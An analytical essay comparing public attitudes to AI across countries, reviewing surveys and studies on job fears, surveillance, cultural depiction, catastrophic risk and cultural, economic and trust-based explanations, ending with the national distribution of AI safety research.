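Far more people say they fear job losses when a pollster asks about them directly. In June 2026, the Pew Research Center found that 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds* reports that about six in ten people in Britain think AI will eliminate more jobs than it creates, although they are somewhat less concerned about their own jobs. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that 57% of people across the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland were concerned about AI's effect on employment and 60% about its effect on relationships, a worry that Anthropic's interviewees raised much less often.

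S&P Global (2026) found that young adults in India strongly agreed that AI would replace jobs, while those in China and South Korea shared this fear less intensely. Enthusiasm for AI alone can't explain the difference between India and China, since both populations rank among the more enthusiastic in online surveys.

Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* cites Stanford figures showing that more than 85% of Chinese respondents consider AI more beneficial than harmful. Youth unemployment is close to 17%, and the article asks why people in China embrace a technology that they know is likely to take away more jobs. But people can view AI favourably and still fear unemployment. A graduate in Wuhan, for example, may think that AI will make China richer and also make it harder for her to find work.

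Research that measures acceptance and fear separately supports this. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* summarises a study by Sindermann and colleagues (2022) that compared people in China and Germany. The Chinese participants were more accepting of AI, but the researchers did not find a corresponding difference in fear. If the researchers had asked only whether the benefits of AI outweigh the harms, readers might have concluded that the Chinese participants were less afraid.

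### Surveillance

Anthropic's figures suggest that Western Europeans worry about surveillance and East Asians hardly do. The figures provide very little information about China, because Claude is not officially available in mainland China and the East Asians whom Anthropic quotes by country are from Japan and South Korea.

In April 2024, two researchers affiliated with Peking University surveyed 1,028 students at Peking and Tsinghua, China's two most prestigious universities, through online forums that only current students can use. When the students ranked the risks of AI, 27% put its use for surveillance first, more than chose any other risk. Misinformation and threats to human existence also ranked high, while bias came near the bottom. Even so, 80% thought that AI would do more good than harm, and 85% wanted the Chinese government to regulate it.

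The students are an elite group and probably know more about AI than most Chinese people. Their ranking also doesn't measure how worried they were, since a student could put surveillance first and still be only mildly concerned about it. Only 31% said they worried about AI's effects on their daily lives.

*Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* compares how people in Germany and China rated 71 things that AI might do within ten years, from flying aircraft to destroying humanity. Participants rated each one for likelihood, personal risk, benefit and overall value, and the researchers converted the ratings to scales from −100 to +100. Both groups rated AI that supervises people's private lives among the riskiest, with risk scores of +73 in Germany and +40 in China.

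On average across the scenarios, the German participants saw more risk (+18, compared with +4) and less value (−12, compared with +20). But the two groups agreed considerably about which prospects were better and which were worse (the correlation between their value ratings was 0.63). They thus seem to have differed more in how negative they were about AI in general than in which things worried them.

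The researchers also modelled how risk and benefit combine into an overall judgement:

value = *c* + *r* × risk + *s* × benefit

A scenario that people rated as neutral for both risk and benefit still seemed mildly good to the Chinese participants (*c* was about +10 points) and mildly bad to the Germans (about −10). Greater fear in Germany therefore can't fully explain the gap in attitudes. Risk lowered the Chinese participants' judgements somewhat more than it did the Germans' (*r* was −0.46 in China and −0.34 in Germany).

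These results come from only 52 people in Germany and 60 in China, whom the researchers recruited through friends, relatives and their contacts. Most were young and highly educated, and women made up a much larger share of the Chinese group. Each person rated only 15 of the 71 scenarios, so about a dozen people in each country judged any given one. Some scores look like noise. For example, one of the highest risk ratings in Germany, +83, was for AI increasing social justice. Such noise also weakens correlations, so the true correlation between the two groups' ratings could be higher than 0.63.

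A larger study shows how much attitudes to surveillance depend on what the system does. *AI Eyes on the Road* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked 601 people in China, Europe and the United States to rate each of three traffic-monitoring systems on scales from 1 to 7. In the first, human operators watch the camera footage. In the second, AI analyses the footage to recognise accidents and violations and identify the vehicles and pedestrians involved. The third adds facial recognition and displays offenders' photographs, names and ID details on roadside screens.

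| | China | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance: human operators | 4.99 | 4.93 | 4.86 |
| Acceptance: AI | 5.04 | 4.00 | 3.74 |
| Acceptance: AI with public shaming | 4.77 | 3.01 | 3.18 |
| Perceived risk: human operators | 4.21 | 4.12 | 4.12 |
| Perceived risk: AI | 4.27 | 4.88 | 4.98 |
| Perceived risk: AI with public shaming | 4.46 | 5.44 | 5.37 |

People in China, Europe and the United States felt much the same about ordinary surveillance cameras. Adding AI made almost no difference in China but lowered acceptance by about one point in Europe and the United States. Adding public shaming lowered it by another point in Europe, about half a point in the United States, and only slightly in China. A survey that asked only about "surveillance cameras" would have missed the large cultural difference in attitudes to AI cameras.

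The design deals with some of the problems that affect the big opinion polls. If people in one country tend to rate everything higher, that tendency cancels out when each person's rating of one system is compared with their rating of another. Careless clicking can't explain the Chinese averages close to 5, although the scores are nearly flat, as they might be if some respondents had clicked the same answer each time. Two of the four questions about acceptance were worded negatively, asking for example whether such systems should be illegal, so anyone who gave the same answer to all four would score exactly 4.

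Other weaknesses remain. Wang and colleagues recruited people partly through snowball sampling, in which participants pass the survey on to others. They offered the survey only in English and Chinese, so the Europeans who took part were comfortable in one of those languages. It is also hard to know how openly people in China will criticise a system their police already use.

The Chinese results on cameras are consistent with the students' ranking. Road cameras have the obvious benefit of reducing accidents, whereas the students were thinking about surveillance in general. Students at elite universities may also have stronger views than other people. Asking the same Chinese sample about monitoring at crossings, in classrooms and in messaging apps could show which explanation is right.

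### Depictions of culture

People also fear that AI will misrepresent what is sacred or painful to them, a fear that is not one of Anthropic's main categories. Between September 2024 and January 2025, van Liemt and colleagues at Google studied this fear in the same 13-country survey that asked which identities matter most. They asked people whether any aspects of their culture should never appear in the text, images and other content that generative AI produces.

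The share who said yes was 28% in Brazil, 29% in France, 33% in Germany, 35% in both Indonesia and Japan, 39% in India and 41% in Italy. These figures don't divide neatly between rich and poor countries or between East and West. Italy's share is only 2 points above India's but 12 points above France's, in a set of figures that spans 13 points.

The subjects people wanted to keep away from AI varied more. Religion and tradition came up in every country, including sacred texts, symbols and rituals. Germans, South Koreans and Americans often mentioned painful history. Some Germans named Hitler, and some Americans named slavery. Europeans and Brazilians frequently cited music and art. Caste was among the three most important identities for 12% of Indians and 11% of people in the United Arab Emirates, compared with 4% of respondents overall. Of the respondents who chose it, 65% also considered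 it sensitive for AI to depict.

Age differences between the samples limit these comparisons. According to the researchers' table of participants, everyone in the Nigerian sample was under 35, and more than half of the Americans were under 25. A difference between Nigeria and Italy could therefore be partly due to age.

### Catastrophic risk

Of the people Anthropic interviewed, 6.7% (about 5,400) raised existential risk, a category that covered human extinction and uncontrollable or misaligned AI. Existential risk was less prominent in Africa, South and Southeast Asia, and Latin America, where worries about unreliability and jobs were more prominent. The 6.7% figure may be too low because someone who feared AI making decisions without oversight could be counted under loss of autonomy instead.

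Direct questions produce much higher numbers. Trippenbach and colleagues write that around 60% of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI. Both figures can be right, because few people think of the danger unprompted but many agree that it is worrying once someone mentions it. Comparing an open question in one country with a direct question in another would therefore show a large difference even if people in both countries held the same views.

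Comparisons between regions can easily mislead. In the survey of Chinese students, respondents ranked misaligned AI last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. American adults also ranked AI last when the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked them a nearly identical question, so the students' ranking does not by itself suggest a distinctively Chinese lack of concern.

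Americans seemed to consider the danger more likely than the students did. About 17% of the students agreed that AI could threaten the existence of the human race, and 64% disagreed. In a YouGov poll with a very similar question, 17% of Americans called extinction from AI very likely and another 27% called it somewhat likely. However, the two surveys used different answer scales, and one sampled elite students while the other sampled adults of all ages.

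In *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*, German participants rated AI that humans can no longer control as riskier than Chinese participants did (risk scores of +70 and +7), but Chinese participants rated AI more intelligent than humans as riskier (+40, compared with +15 in Germany). Each score is based on about a dozen ratings, so neither result is reliable. A firmer answer would require asking national samples in countries such as the United States, Germany, China, India and Nigeria the same question about losing control of AI, in equivalent words, and reporting the results by country, and none of the figures above meets that standard.

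Fear of a danger is also different from willingness to act on it. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst. Even among people aged 18 to 24, existential risk came only fourth.

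This method ranks messages against each other, so last place doesn't mean that people dismissed the danger. Wording can also strongly affect a theme's average when the theme has only three messages. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health. Because everyone in the test lived in the United States, it can't show whether warnings of extinction would move people in Germany or India more than they moved Americans.

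## Are the differences due to culture, or to income, politics and history?

Culture probably accounts for some of the differences between countries, but nobody has separated its effect from those of politics, history and economic expectations. National income alone explains little of the variation.

The differences between countries are also small compared with those within them. *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence* (Rice and Wu, 2025) analysed a Pew telephone survey of 32,330 adults in 20 countries and territories from December 2019 to March 2020. Among people who gave a clear answer, the share who called AI a good thing for society ranged from 43% in France to 85% in India, but where people lived accounted for only 6.7% of the variance in the answers.

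A small percentage of variance is compatible with a large gap. Suppose that 60% of people in one country and 80% in another of the same size call AI good, so that the average is 70%. The share of the variance that lies between the two countries is

(0.8 − 0.7)² ÷ (0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 0.05

A 20-point gap therefore accounts for about 5% of the variance, because most of the disagreement is among people in the same country. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of support for military AI in nine countries, also found that about 5% of the variance was between countries. Even a complete explanation of national differences would not explain why people in the same country disagree about AI.

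### Groups that choose their dangers

The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Risk and Culture* (1982) that people face more dangers than they can attend to, so each group focuses on those that threaten its way of life. For example, people who distrust big business have a reason to take industrial pollution seriously, because it discredits companies they already dislike, while people who value free markets have a reason to play it down, because taking it seriously would justify regulation. If the theory is right, people's fears of different hazards should be related. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026), which applies the theory to AI and driving safety in the United States, describes this as risk perceptions that vary together across hazards because they reflect the same worldview.

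The legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues turned the theory into survey scales that measure whether people favour hierarchy or equality, and individual freedom or the community. They called this approach cultural cognition. In *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* (2009), they gave some Americans balanced information about nanotechnology and gave others none. Among people who received no information, opinions of nanotechnology differed little by worldview. Among those who read the information, people who favoured hierarchy and individual freedom saw mostly benefits, and people who favoured equality and community saw mostly risks. If people respond to information about AI in the same way, teaching the public about it could increase disagreement.

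Some evidence suggests that worldviews affect attitudes to AI too. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) summarises a 2023 study by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, which found that individualism and egalitarianism shape attitudes to the adoption and governance of AI. Rice and Wu cite a Spanish survey in which people with egalitarian views were more opposed to AI, as the theory would predict. But they also cite a 2020 survey of Americans in which liberals supported AI more than conservatives did, perhaps because they trusted scientists more. Liberals and egalitarians aren't exactly the same people, but the American result is evidence against the idea that the political left is more worried about AI everywhere.

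Flanders and Nungsari tested more broadly whether people's values predict their views of AI. They used provisional data from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study, covering 40,960 people in 24 countries and territories. A computer sorted respondents into eleven groups by values and social position, without using their answers about AI. The share who said AI is good rather than bad for humanity ranged from 49% among "religious social traditionalists" to 62% among "secular private-choice individualists". Group membership explained 0.7% of the variance in answers to this question.

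This exploratory preprint doesn't use Kahan's scales, and many people changed groups when the researchers varied the sorting method. But in two other versions with equal numbers from each country, the groups still explained no more than about 1%. So people who share a broad outlook on religion, family and authority mostly don't share a view of AI. One possible reason is that parties and churches in most countries haven't yet told their followers what to think about it.

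Applying a theory about groups within the United States to whole nations is also risky. Under Kahan's theory, individualists should be relaxed about a technology that private companies sell. Americans have a reputation for individualism, but they are among the people most worried about AI.

### Independent and interdependent selves

Another branch of cultural psychology predicts that individualists will be more wary of AI. It distinguishes people with an independent view of the self, who act on their surroundings, from people with an interdependent view, who adjust to them. In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) reasoned that the first group would want to control AI, while the second would want to feel connected to it and would accept being influenced by it.

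The researchers first checked whether the groups they wanted to compare held different ideas of the self. They showed 131 European Americans, 121 African Americans and 121 Chinese people seven pictures of a person and an environment, with arrows of varying sizes showing how strongly each influenced the other. On a scale where 7 meant the person strongly influences the environment, the average ideal was 4.5 for European Americans, 4.2 for African Americans and 3.6 for Chinese people.

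The main study involved 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people. Each participant read about one of six imaginary systems, such as an AI that manages a home or monitors endangered species. They rated how important it was to control the AI and to feel connected to it, then made nine choices between a more passive and a more active AI. The table gives the two ratings and two of the nine choices.

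| | European American | African American | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of controlling AI (1–5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of feeling connected to AI (1–5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| Prefer AI with feelings and emotions | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| Prefer AI with autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |

Group membership explained 5% of the variance in the importance of control, 17% in the importance of connection and 33% in the overall preference for an active AI. The last two figures are far larger than the share of variance that country explains in opinion polls. A general tendency to agree can't account for the results, because Chinese participants gave higher ratings for connection but lower ratings for control. The Chinese sample was younger, better off relative to the rest of China and 70% male, but the differences remained when Ge and colleagues controlled for age, income, gender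 and familiarity with AI.

However, this research doesn't show that ideas of the self cause these preferences. Ge and colleagues measured ideas of the self in one study and preferences about AI in another, with different participants. They therefore couldn't check whether the more interdependent people within each group also wanted more connection with AI, as the theory predicts. African Americans also did not differ significantly from European Americans in their ideas of the self in the first study, yet in the second they clearly wanted more connection with AI and a more active AI, so something other than the measured ideas of the self may be responsible.

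The participants also described an ideal AI, which is different from saying what they fear about AI. Someone who cares a lot about controlling AI presumably has more reason to fear losing control of it, but the study didn't measure that fear. Chinese participants still rated control well above the middle of the scale.

### Is Japan at ease with robots because of Shinto?

A popular explanation for the low level of worry in Japan is that Shinto and Buddhist traditions draw no sharp line between living beings and objects. According to this account, lifelike machines frighten people raised in a religion that reserves souls for humans, but not people who can imagine a spirit in a rock or a doll.

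The best evidence on this question compares people within each country. Rice and Wu summarise a 2023 study by Ikari and colleagues, who asked people in Japan and the United States how much moral concern robots deserve. In Japan, religious people and those with animist beliefs showed more concern for robots, while in the United States they showed less. So religion seems to affect attitudes to robots differently in the two countries. But Japanese people who saw humans as more important than other beings also showed more concern, which doesn't fit the idea that this concern comes from blurring the line between humans and other things. People can also care about how a robot dog is treated and still worry about an algorithm that screens job applications.

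Other studies question whether Japanese people are unusually fond of robots. When Bartneck and colleagues (2007) surveyed people in seven countries, Americans had the least negative attitudes toward robots, and the Japanese were not particularly positive. MacDorman and colleagues, in *Does Japan Really Have Robot Mania?* (2009), tested how quickly staff at a Japanese and an American university associated words and images. The Japanese staff had much more experience with robots, but both groups more readily associated humans with pleasant things and robots with weapons than the reverse.

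Animism also isn't necessary for a favourable view of AI. In the survey that Rice and Wu analysed, 78% of both Japanese people and South Koreans called AI good for society, as did 74% of Swedes and Spaniards. If Shinto were the main cause, religious Japanese people should have been noticeably keener than secular ones. They were slightly keener, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Other explanations for Japan's attitude include its ageing population, some of whom use household robots, and its long experience of industrial robots.

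### Would you accept an AI judge?

In *Fears about Artificial Intelligence across 20 countries and six domains of application*, Dong, Conway and colleagues (2026) suggested a more general mechanism, in which people compare the traits a job requires with the traits AI could have, and fear AI in that job if it falls short. People everywhere could make this comparison in the same way and still reach different results, because people in different countries expect different things of a judge or of AI.

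Dong and colleagues surveyed 500 people in each of 20 countries through an online panel. Each country's sample was representative by age and gender. Participants rated how warm, sincere, tolerant, fair, competent, determined, intelligent and imaginative a good doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker and journalist should be. They then watched a one-minute video explaining AI and rated how far AI "at its full potential" could have each trait. Finally, they rated how afraid they were of AI doing each job. All ratings were from 0 to 100.

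The researchers scored each person's view of each job from 0 to 8, counting the traits for which AI's potential equals or exceeds what the job requires. The following invented ratings show how the measure would work for one American thinking about judges.

| Trait | A good judge should be | AI could be | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 95 | 70 | No |
| Competent | 95 | 90 | No |
| Intelligent | 90 | 95 | Yes |
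| Sincere | 85 | 40 | No |
| Tolerant | 75 | 60 | No |
| Determined | 70 | 80 | Yes |
| Warm | 45 | 30 | No |
| Imaginative | 40 | 50 | Yes |

This American's score is 3. In the real data, fear was about one point lower, out of 100, for each additional match. If she came to believe that AI could be as fair and as competent as a judge needs to be, her score would rise to 5, and the model would predict a drop in fear of about two points. That seems far too little for such a large change of mind. One reason may be that the count treats falling slightly short on competence the same as falling far short on sincerity, and gives a judge's imagination the same weight as fairness.

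The number of matches explained only 0.4% of the variance in fear across individuals. It explained 40% when Dong and colleagues instead compared 120 averages, one for each job in each country. The second figure is much higher partly because averaging 500 people's answers removes most of the individual variation that the model can't explain.

The 40% also overstates how well the model explains cultural differences, because some of it comes from predicting patterns found nearly everywhere, such as people fearing AI judges more than AI journalists. When the researchers allowed each job its own baseline level of fear, the figure fell to 15%. Both versions also give each country its own baseline, which accounts for much of the difference in overall fear between countries. The model is therefore better at explaining which jobs people in a country worry about than why people in India worry more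 than people in Japan.

Average fear differed between countries by more than chance would explain. It was above 64 in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States and below 53 in Turkey, Japan and China. To estimate the variation due to chance, Dong and colleagues built 20 artificial countries by drawing people at random from the whole sample. For any given job, the standard deviation of average fear was between 1 and 2 points across the artificial countries and between about 4 and 6 points across the real ones.

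In China, Japan and Turkey, the expected relationship between matches and fear didn't appear. Dong and colleagues note that a few exceptions among 20 countries could be due to chance. But these were also the three least fearful countries, and China and Japan are the ones researchers most often try to explain with cultural theories. Perhaps people who aren't very afraid don't compare traits. The model also substantially underestimated fear of AI judges, presumably because people object to a machine having power over their freedom, however fair it is. Max Planck Society's *How cultural factors shape perceptions of AI in the workplace* offers a similar explanation for why people fear AI journalists least: readers, unlike defendants given a verdict, can decide for themselves what to make of a news story.

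The researchers also checked whether a country's level of fear correlated with its gross domestic product, rule of law, religiosity or several standard measures of culture, including individualism. None of the correlations was statistically significant for any job. But with only 20 countries, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant, so the study could have missed a moderate influence of income or culture.

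### Income, jobs and expected gains

Pollsters often divide countries into emerging economies, where people are excited about AI, and established ones, where they are nervous. Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI* offers three reasons why people in richer countries might worry more. They are more aware of the threat to jobs, they have more experience with information technology and so know more about its dangers, and more of them do the service work that generative AI can automate.

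These explanations are plausible, but they fit the wealthy parts of Asia badly. In Rice and Wu's data, Singapore, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were four of the five places most favourable to AI, and all four are rich and have many office workers. Malaysians and Brazilians, who are poorer, were about as lukewarm about AI as Germans and Australians.

Evidence within countries also counts against the idea that wealth itself makes people nervous about AI. In the 2020 American survey, people with higher incomes were more supportive of AI, and in the Spanish survey, people with lower incomes were more opposed. Similarly, Rice and Wu found that more educated people were generally more favourable to AI, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that knowing about technology makes people aware of its dangers. India was the only place where more educated people were significantly less favourable, perhaps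 because educated Indians hold the jobs that AI threatens.

People's attitudes to AI may depend more on what they expect to gain from it than on how well off they are. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that perceived benefits influenced how positively people felt about AI more than perceived risks did. In the 2026 AI Monitor, Ipsos found that Americans were more likely than people in any of the other 31 countries to think AI would make their national economy worse. Expecting to lose from AI could easily make people nervous about it. But the nervousness could also come first, since people who dislike AI for other reasons will probably tell a pollster that it is bad for the economy too.

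Ipsos also contrasts countries whose people want to protect the status quo with countries whose people want to change it. On this view, a Canadian with a secure job and a pension sees mainly what AI could take away, while an Indonesian who is dissatisfied with how things are sees a chance of something better. Ipsos' *AI Monitor* supports this with the finding that people in Indonesia, Thailand, South Africa and Colombia are among the most worried about environmental collapse, but are more willing than others to say that AI's benefits outweigh its environmental costs. So they aren't simply more cheerful, and they might accept the costs because they badly want change.

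The contrast can account for some cases that income can't, because wealth doesn't always bring satisfaction. But it needs an independent measure of how much people want change. Otherwise, researchers could too easily infer from people's liking for AI that their country wants change. A pollster could ask people how much they would like their society to stay as it is, then test whether the answers predict views of AI within each country as well as between countries.

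### Trust in government and in science

People who trust their government to control AI have less reason to fear it. *'Anglosphere' most nervous about rise of AI, global survey finds* (Booth, 2025), a Guardian article on the 2025 Ipsos survey, reports that the split between worried and excited countries appears to follow how much people trust their governments to regulate AI. But a correlation between national averages can't show that trust reduces worry. Americans may doubt that their government can regulate AI because they already think AI is dangerous.

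Rice and Wu's data allow a better test, since the survey asked each person about trust as well as AI. It asked how much they trusted the government, the military, the news media, scientists and business leaders to do what is right for the country, not whether they trusted anyone to regulate AI. Each additional point of average trust on a four-point scale multiplied the odds of calling AI good by 1.66, which would raise a group's approval from 57% to 69%. But a full point would be a very large difference between two countries' averages, more than one and a half times the standard deviation among individuals, and it would produce only a 12-point gap in approval. General trust of this kind can't explain a gap as large as the one between France and India.

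Trust also didn't predict opinion everywhere. Its effect was strongest in Japan, but wasn't statistically significant in India, South Korea or Taiwan, three of the places most favourable to AI. Distrust can also make AI more attractive. Flanders and Nungsari cite Molina and Sundar's experiment on content moderation, in which people who distrusted other humans trusted AI more. Similarly, a driver who expects the traffic police to ask for a bribe might prefer a camera. Flanders and Nungsari found that, among people with similar views on other subjects, those with more confidence in the government sometimes had a less favourable view of AI.

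International politics may also matter. In some of the countries *Beyond Killer Robots* covers, people who distrusted Russia were more supportive of military AI. Someone there could find AI weapons frightening and still want their own army to have them.

Faith in science predicts favourable views of AI better than trust in institutions does. In 19 of the 20 places they studied, Rice and Wu found that people who thought science had a mostly positive effect on society were more likely to call AI good. In the World Values Survey data, thinking that science and technology make the world better was the strongest single predictor of a favourable view of AI. But a general liking for technology is close to the attitude that researchers want to explain, so they would still have to find out where that liking comes from.

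Faith in science also does not explain why some countries have the most favourable views of AI. Flanders and Nungsari sorted the 24 countries and territories into three groups by their values. The religious and traditional group (Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco) had the least faith in science but the most favourable view of AI. On average, 66% of those with an opinion said AI was good, compared with 61% in the secular group, which includes the United States, Sweden and Japan. Within the religious group, faith in science had no clear relationship with views of AI. Many people there had never heard of AI, so those who gave an opinion may not be typical.

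### Media and censorship

There is little evidence that newspapers and films create national differences in attitudes to AI, though they plausibly could, since most people know AI mainly through what others say about it. Rice and Wu found that people who saw more news about science, or thought the media covered it well, were slightly more favourable to AI, but each factor explained only about 0.1% of the variance. However, the survey questions were about science news in general, so the answers don't distinguish people who often read that AI will cure cancer from people who often read that it will cause mass unemployment.

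Censorship could change people's opinions by keeping bad news from them, or it could make them reluctant to tell a survey that they object to a technology the state promotes. A list experiment could help separate the two effects. Researchers give half the respondents a list of four harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half get the same list plus a sensitive statement, such as "The government is adopting AI too quickly". The difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share who agree with the sensitive statement, without any individual having to reveal an opinion. If this share were much higher than the share who agree when asked directly, people would be hiding their views. If the two shares were similar, people would be reporting their beliefs honestly, though censorship might still have shaped those beliefs.

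### China's "last bus"

Asterisk's essay on China argues that what pollsters call enthusiasm for AI is partly a fear of being left behind, which people learned in the 1990s. As China opened its state enterprises to the market, it adopted the slogan "reduce headcount, increase efficiency". By the end of 1999, more than 24 million state-sector workers had lost their jobs. In Tiexi, a district of the north-eastern city of Shenyang, half of the 300,000 industrial workers were laid off. They also lost the support of the work unit, which had provided housing, medical care and schools, and had often found them a spouse.

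Meanwhile, the economy of the Pearl River Delta in the south grew almost eightfold between 1991 and 2001. Since some people were getting rich while others were losing everything, many concluded that those who failed had been lazy or slow to adapt. Officials encouraged this view by presenting change as inevitable and telling people to seize new opportunities. The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the resulting attitude a "last bus" mentality, the belief that anyone who misses the current opportunity will be left behind for good.

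According to the essay, people in China have since treated one skill after another as their last chance to avoid being left behind. First it was English, then coding, and in 2023 more than 250,000 people paid for basic courses in AI. In 2026, people queued outside technology companies to have engineers install OpenClaw, an AI agent, on their phones, although the state had warned of its security risks. People who learned English in the 1990s might well have agreed that English had more benefits than drawbacks, even if they hated studying it and rarely used it. People who agree that AI has more benefits than drawbacks may likewise not enjoy it or use it much.

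The essay is right that the usual survey questions don't distinguish eagerness from resignation. In one of the surveys it cites, 95% of Chinese respondents were willing to accept AI, and 49% believed it would replace jobs. But the essay offers little evidence that the layoffs caused today's attitudes. The students at Peking and Tsinghua universities who expected more good than harm from AI are too young to remember the 1990s, so they would have to have learned the lesson from parents, schools or official language. People in Taiwan and Singapore also view AI favourably, and they never lived through the Chinese layoffs. China's recent growth also gives people an ordinary reason for optimism, as the essay acknowledges. Someone who has seen high-speed trains and mobile payments transform daily life within 20 years may expect the next technology to help too.

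A survey could distinguish liking AI from fear of being left behind by asking people whether they would use AI if nobody else did, or whether they would be relieved if its development stopped. People who like AI would keep using it and wouldn't want it to stop, while those who use it only out of fear would be relieved. Researchers could also compare people from Shenyang and Guangzhou whose parents had similar jobs in 1995. If the layoffs left a lasting fear, the people from Shenyang should be more likely to use AI and less likely to enjoy it. But Asterisk argues that the mentality has since spread across regions and classes, so a small difference between the two cities wouldn't refute the argument.

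The "last bus" mentality is also hard to classify as either history or culture. If the argument is right, a historical event produced a shared belief that parents and officials then passed on, and such beliefs are part of culture. Ge and colleagues likewise say that ideas of the self reflect people's social and historical conditions. Researchers can, however, test whether people keep an attitude when their circumstances change.

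### How to separate culture from the rest

The most common approach is to compare countries while controlling for other differences between their people. Rice and Wu did this for sex, age, education, religiousness, trust, views of science and science news. The share of variance attributable to country fell only modestly, from 6.7% to 5%. The effect on particular gaps varied:

| Gap in the share who call AI good | Before controls | After controls |
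|---|---|---|
| Japan and Britain | 21 points | 17 points |
| South Korea and Britain | 21 points | 22 points |
| Singapore and Malaysia | 29 points | 19 points |

The gap that remains after controls isn't a measure of culture, because Rice and Wu didn't control for income, job exposure or what people had heard about AI, all of which could contribute to it. Some of the controls are also partly cultural. If Malaysian religious traditions make people warier of AI, controlling for religiousness removes some of the cultural effect. Controlling for trust does the same if people learn trust from their parents.

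*Beyond Killer Robots* found that a meaningful share of the variation between countries in support for military AI reflects differences in how common certain attitudes are, such as optimism about AI and a hawkish view of foreign policy. The perceived risks of AI affected support in much the same way across the nine countries. This suggests that people with the same attitudes would often agree about military AI even if they lived in different countries. These findings don't explain why those attitudes are more common in some countries than in others.

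Broader opinions of AI seem less uniform. Flanders and Nungsari trained a statistical model on 23 of their 24 countries and territories and used it to predict opinions in the remaining one. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model averaged 0.65, but it scored below 0.55 in Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco. The factors that predict support for AI in Canada or Peru evidently don't predict it in the same way in Morocco.

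Comparing groups within one country holds national politics and much of the media constant. Ge and colleagues did this by including African Americans, whose desire to connect with AI fell between that of European Americans and that of Chinese people. But differences between ethnic groups can also come from discrimination, income or where people live, and Ge and colleagues could control only for income.

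Comparing Singapore with Malaysia could help separate the effects of culture from other causes. The two neighbours both have large Chinese, Malay and Indian communities, but in different proportions. In their views of AI risk, Chinese Malaysians should resemble Chinese Singaporeans if ancestral culture matters most, or their Malay neighbours in Penang or Johor if government, schools and the economy matter most. Pollsters could test this by interviewing a few hundred more people from each community.

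Migrants provide the most direct test, because they change countries but bring their upbringing with them. The economists Fernández and Fogli (2009) studied American-born daughters of immigrants. Women whose families came from countries where more women had paid jobs tended to work more, although all had grown up under the same laws and in the same economy. Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of attitudes to AI. Such a study could test, for example, whether Americans with Korean parents worry about AI as little as people in Seoul do, or as much as other Americans of the same age, education and occupation. Children of immigrants make a better test than immigrants themselves, since someone willing to move across the world for a job may also be unusually willing to try a new technology.

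## How concentrated in the United States is research on AI risk?

By most measures, the United States produces more research on AI risk than any other country, but the size of its lead depends on what one counts. American institutions contributed to about a fifth of recent papers on AI safety, very broadly defined, and built about half of the notable AI models of 2025.

These measures can assign a single project to different countries. If a researcher who grew up in Chengdu works at a university in Toronto on a grant from a San Francisco foundation, her paper counts as Canadian by the university's address, American by its funding and Chinese by her upbringing.

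### Papers on AI safety

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research group at Georgetown University in Washington, has the widest count of AI safety research. It trained a machine-learning model to find articles about AI safety in a large database of scholarly work, then sorted them by the countries of the authors' institutions. An article with authors in the United States and China counts for both countries. ETO's *AI safety*, which covers 2019 to 2024, counts 11,829 articles from American institutions, or 21% of the total, and 6,772 from Chinese institutions, or 12%. Germany has 5%, Britain and India 4% each, and Canada 3%.

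Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reports that the Georgetown researchers chose a definition of AI safety that goes well beyond existential risk. The prominent topics in their first analysis included algorithmic fairness and gender bias, so their count of safety research also includes much of AI ethics.

The 21% probably understates the American share, because the total includes articles with no information about the authors' country. The ten leading countries account for only about 57% of the articles, even though articles by authors from several countries are counted more than once. If half of the remaining articles had no known country, the American share of articles with a known country would be about 27%.

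Earlier editions reported a much larger share for the United States. The table combines the newest figures with those in ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* and *Still a drop in the bucket*. ETO defines the most-cited articles as the top 10% in each publication year.

| Years covered | US share of articles | Chinese share of articles | US share of most-cited | Chinese share of most-cited |
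|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | 40% | 12% | 58% | 20% |
| 2018–2023 | 30% | 12% | 44% | 18% |
| 2019–2024 | 21% | 12% | 30% | 16% |

A change of method must explain part of the apparent halving of the American share in two years. In the first edition, 40% of about 30,000 articles were American, or about 12,000. The newest edition has slightly fewer, although it replaces 2017 and 2018 with 2023 and 2024, which should have raised the number because American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* confirms that the new data use different information about authors' institutions and an expanded classification of research fields.

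Some of the narrowing is probably real, though. American articles outnumbered Chinese ones by more than three to one in the first edition and by less than two to one in the newest. Missing addresses alone would lower that ratio only if they affected American papers more than Chinese ones. Chinese output also grew by 365% between 2019 and 2024, and Indian output by 1,481% from a very low base.

The United States has had a larger share of safety research than of AI research in general. ETO's *The state of global AI research* found that American authors contributed to 18% of all AI articles and Chinese authors to 25%. In the two older counts of safety research, the American share was 30% or 40%. All of these figures leave out articles published only in Chinese.

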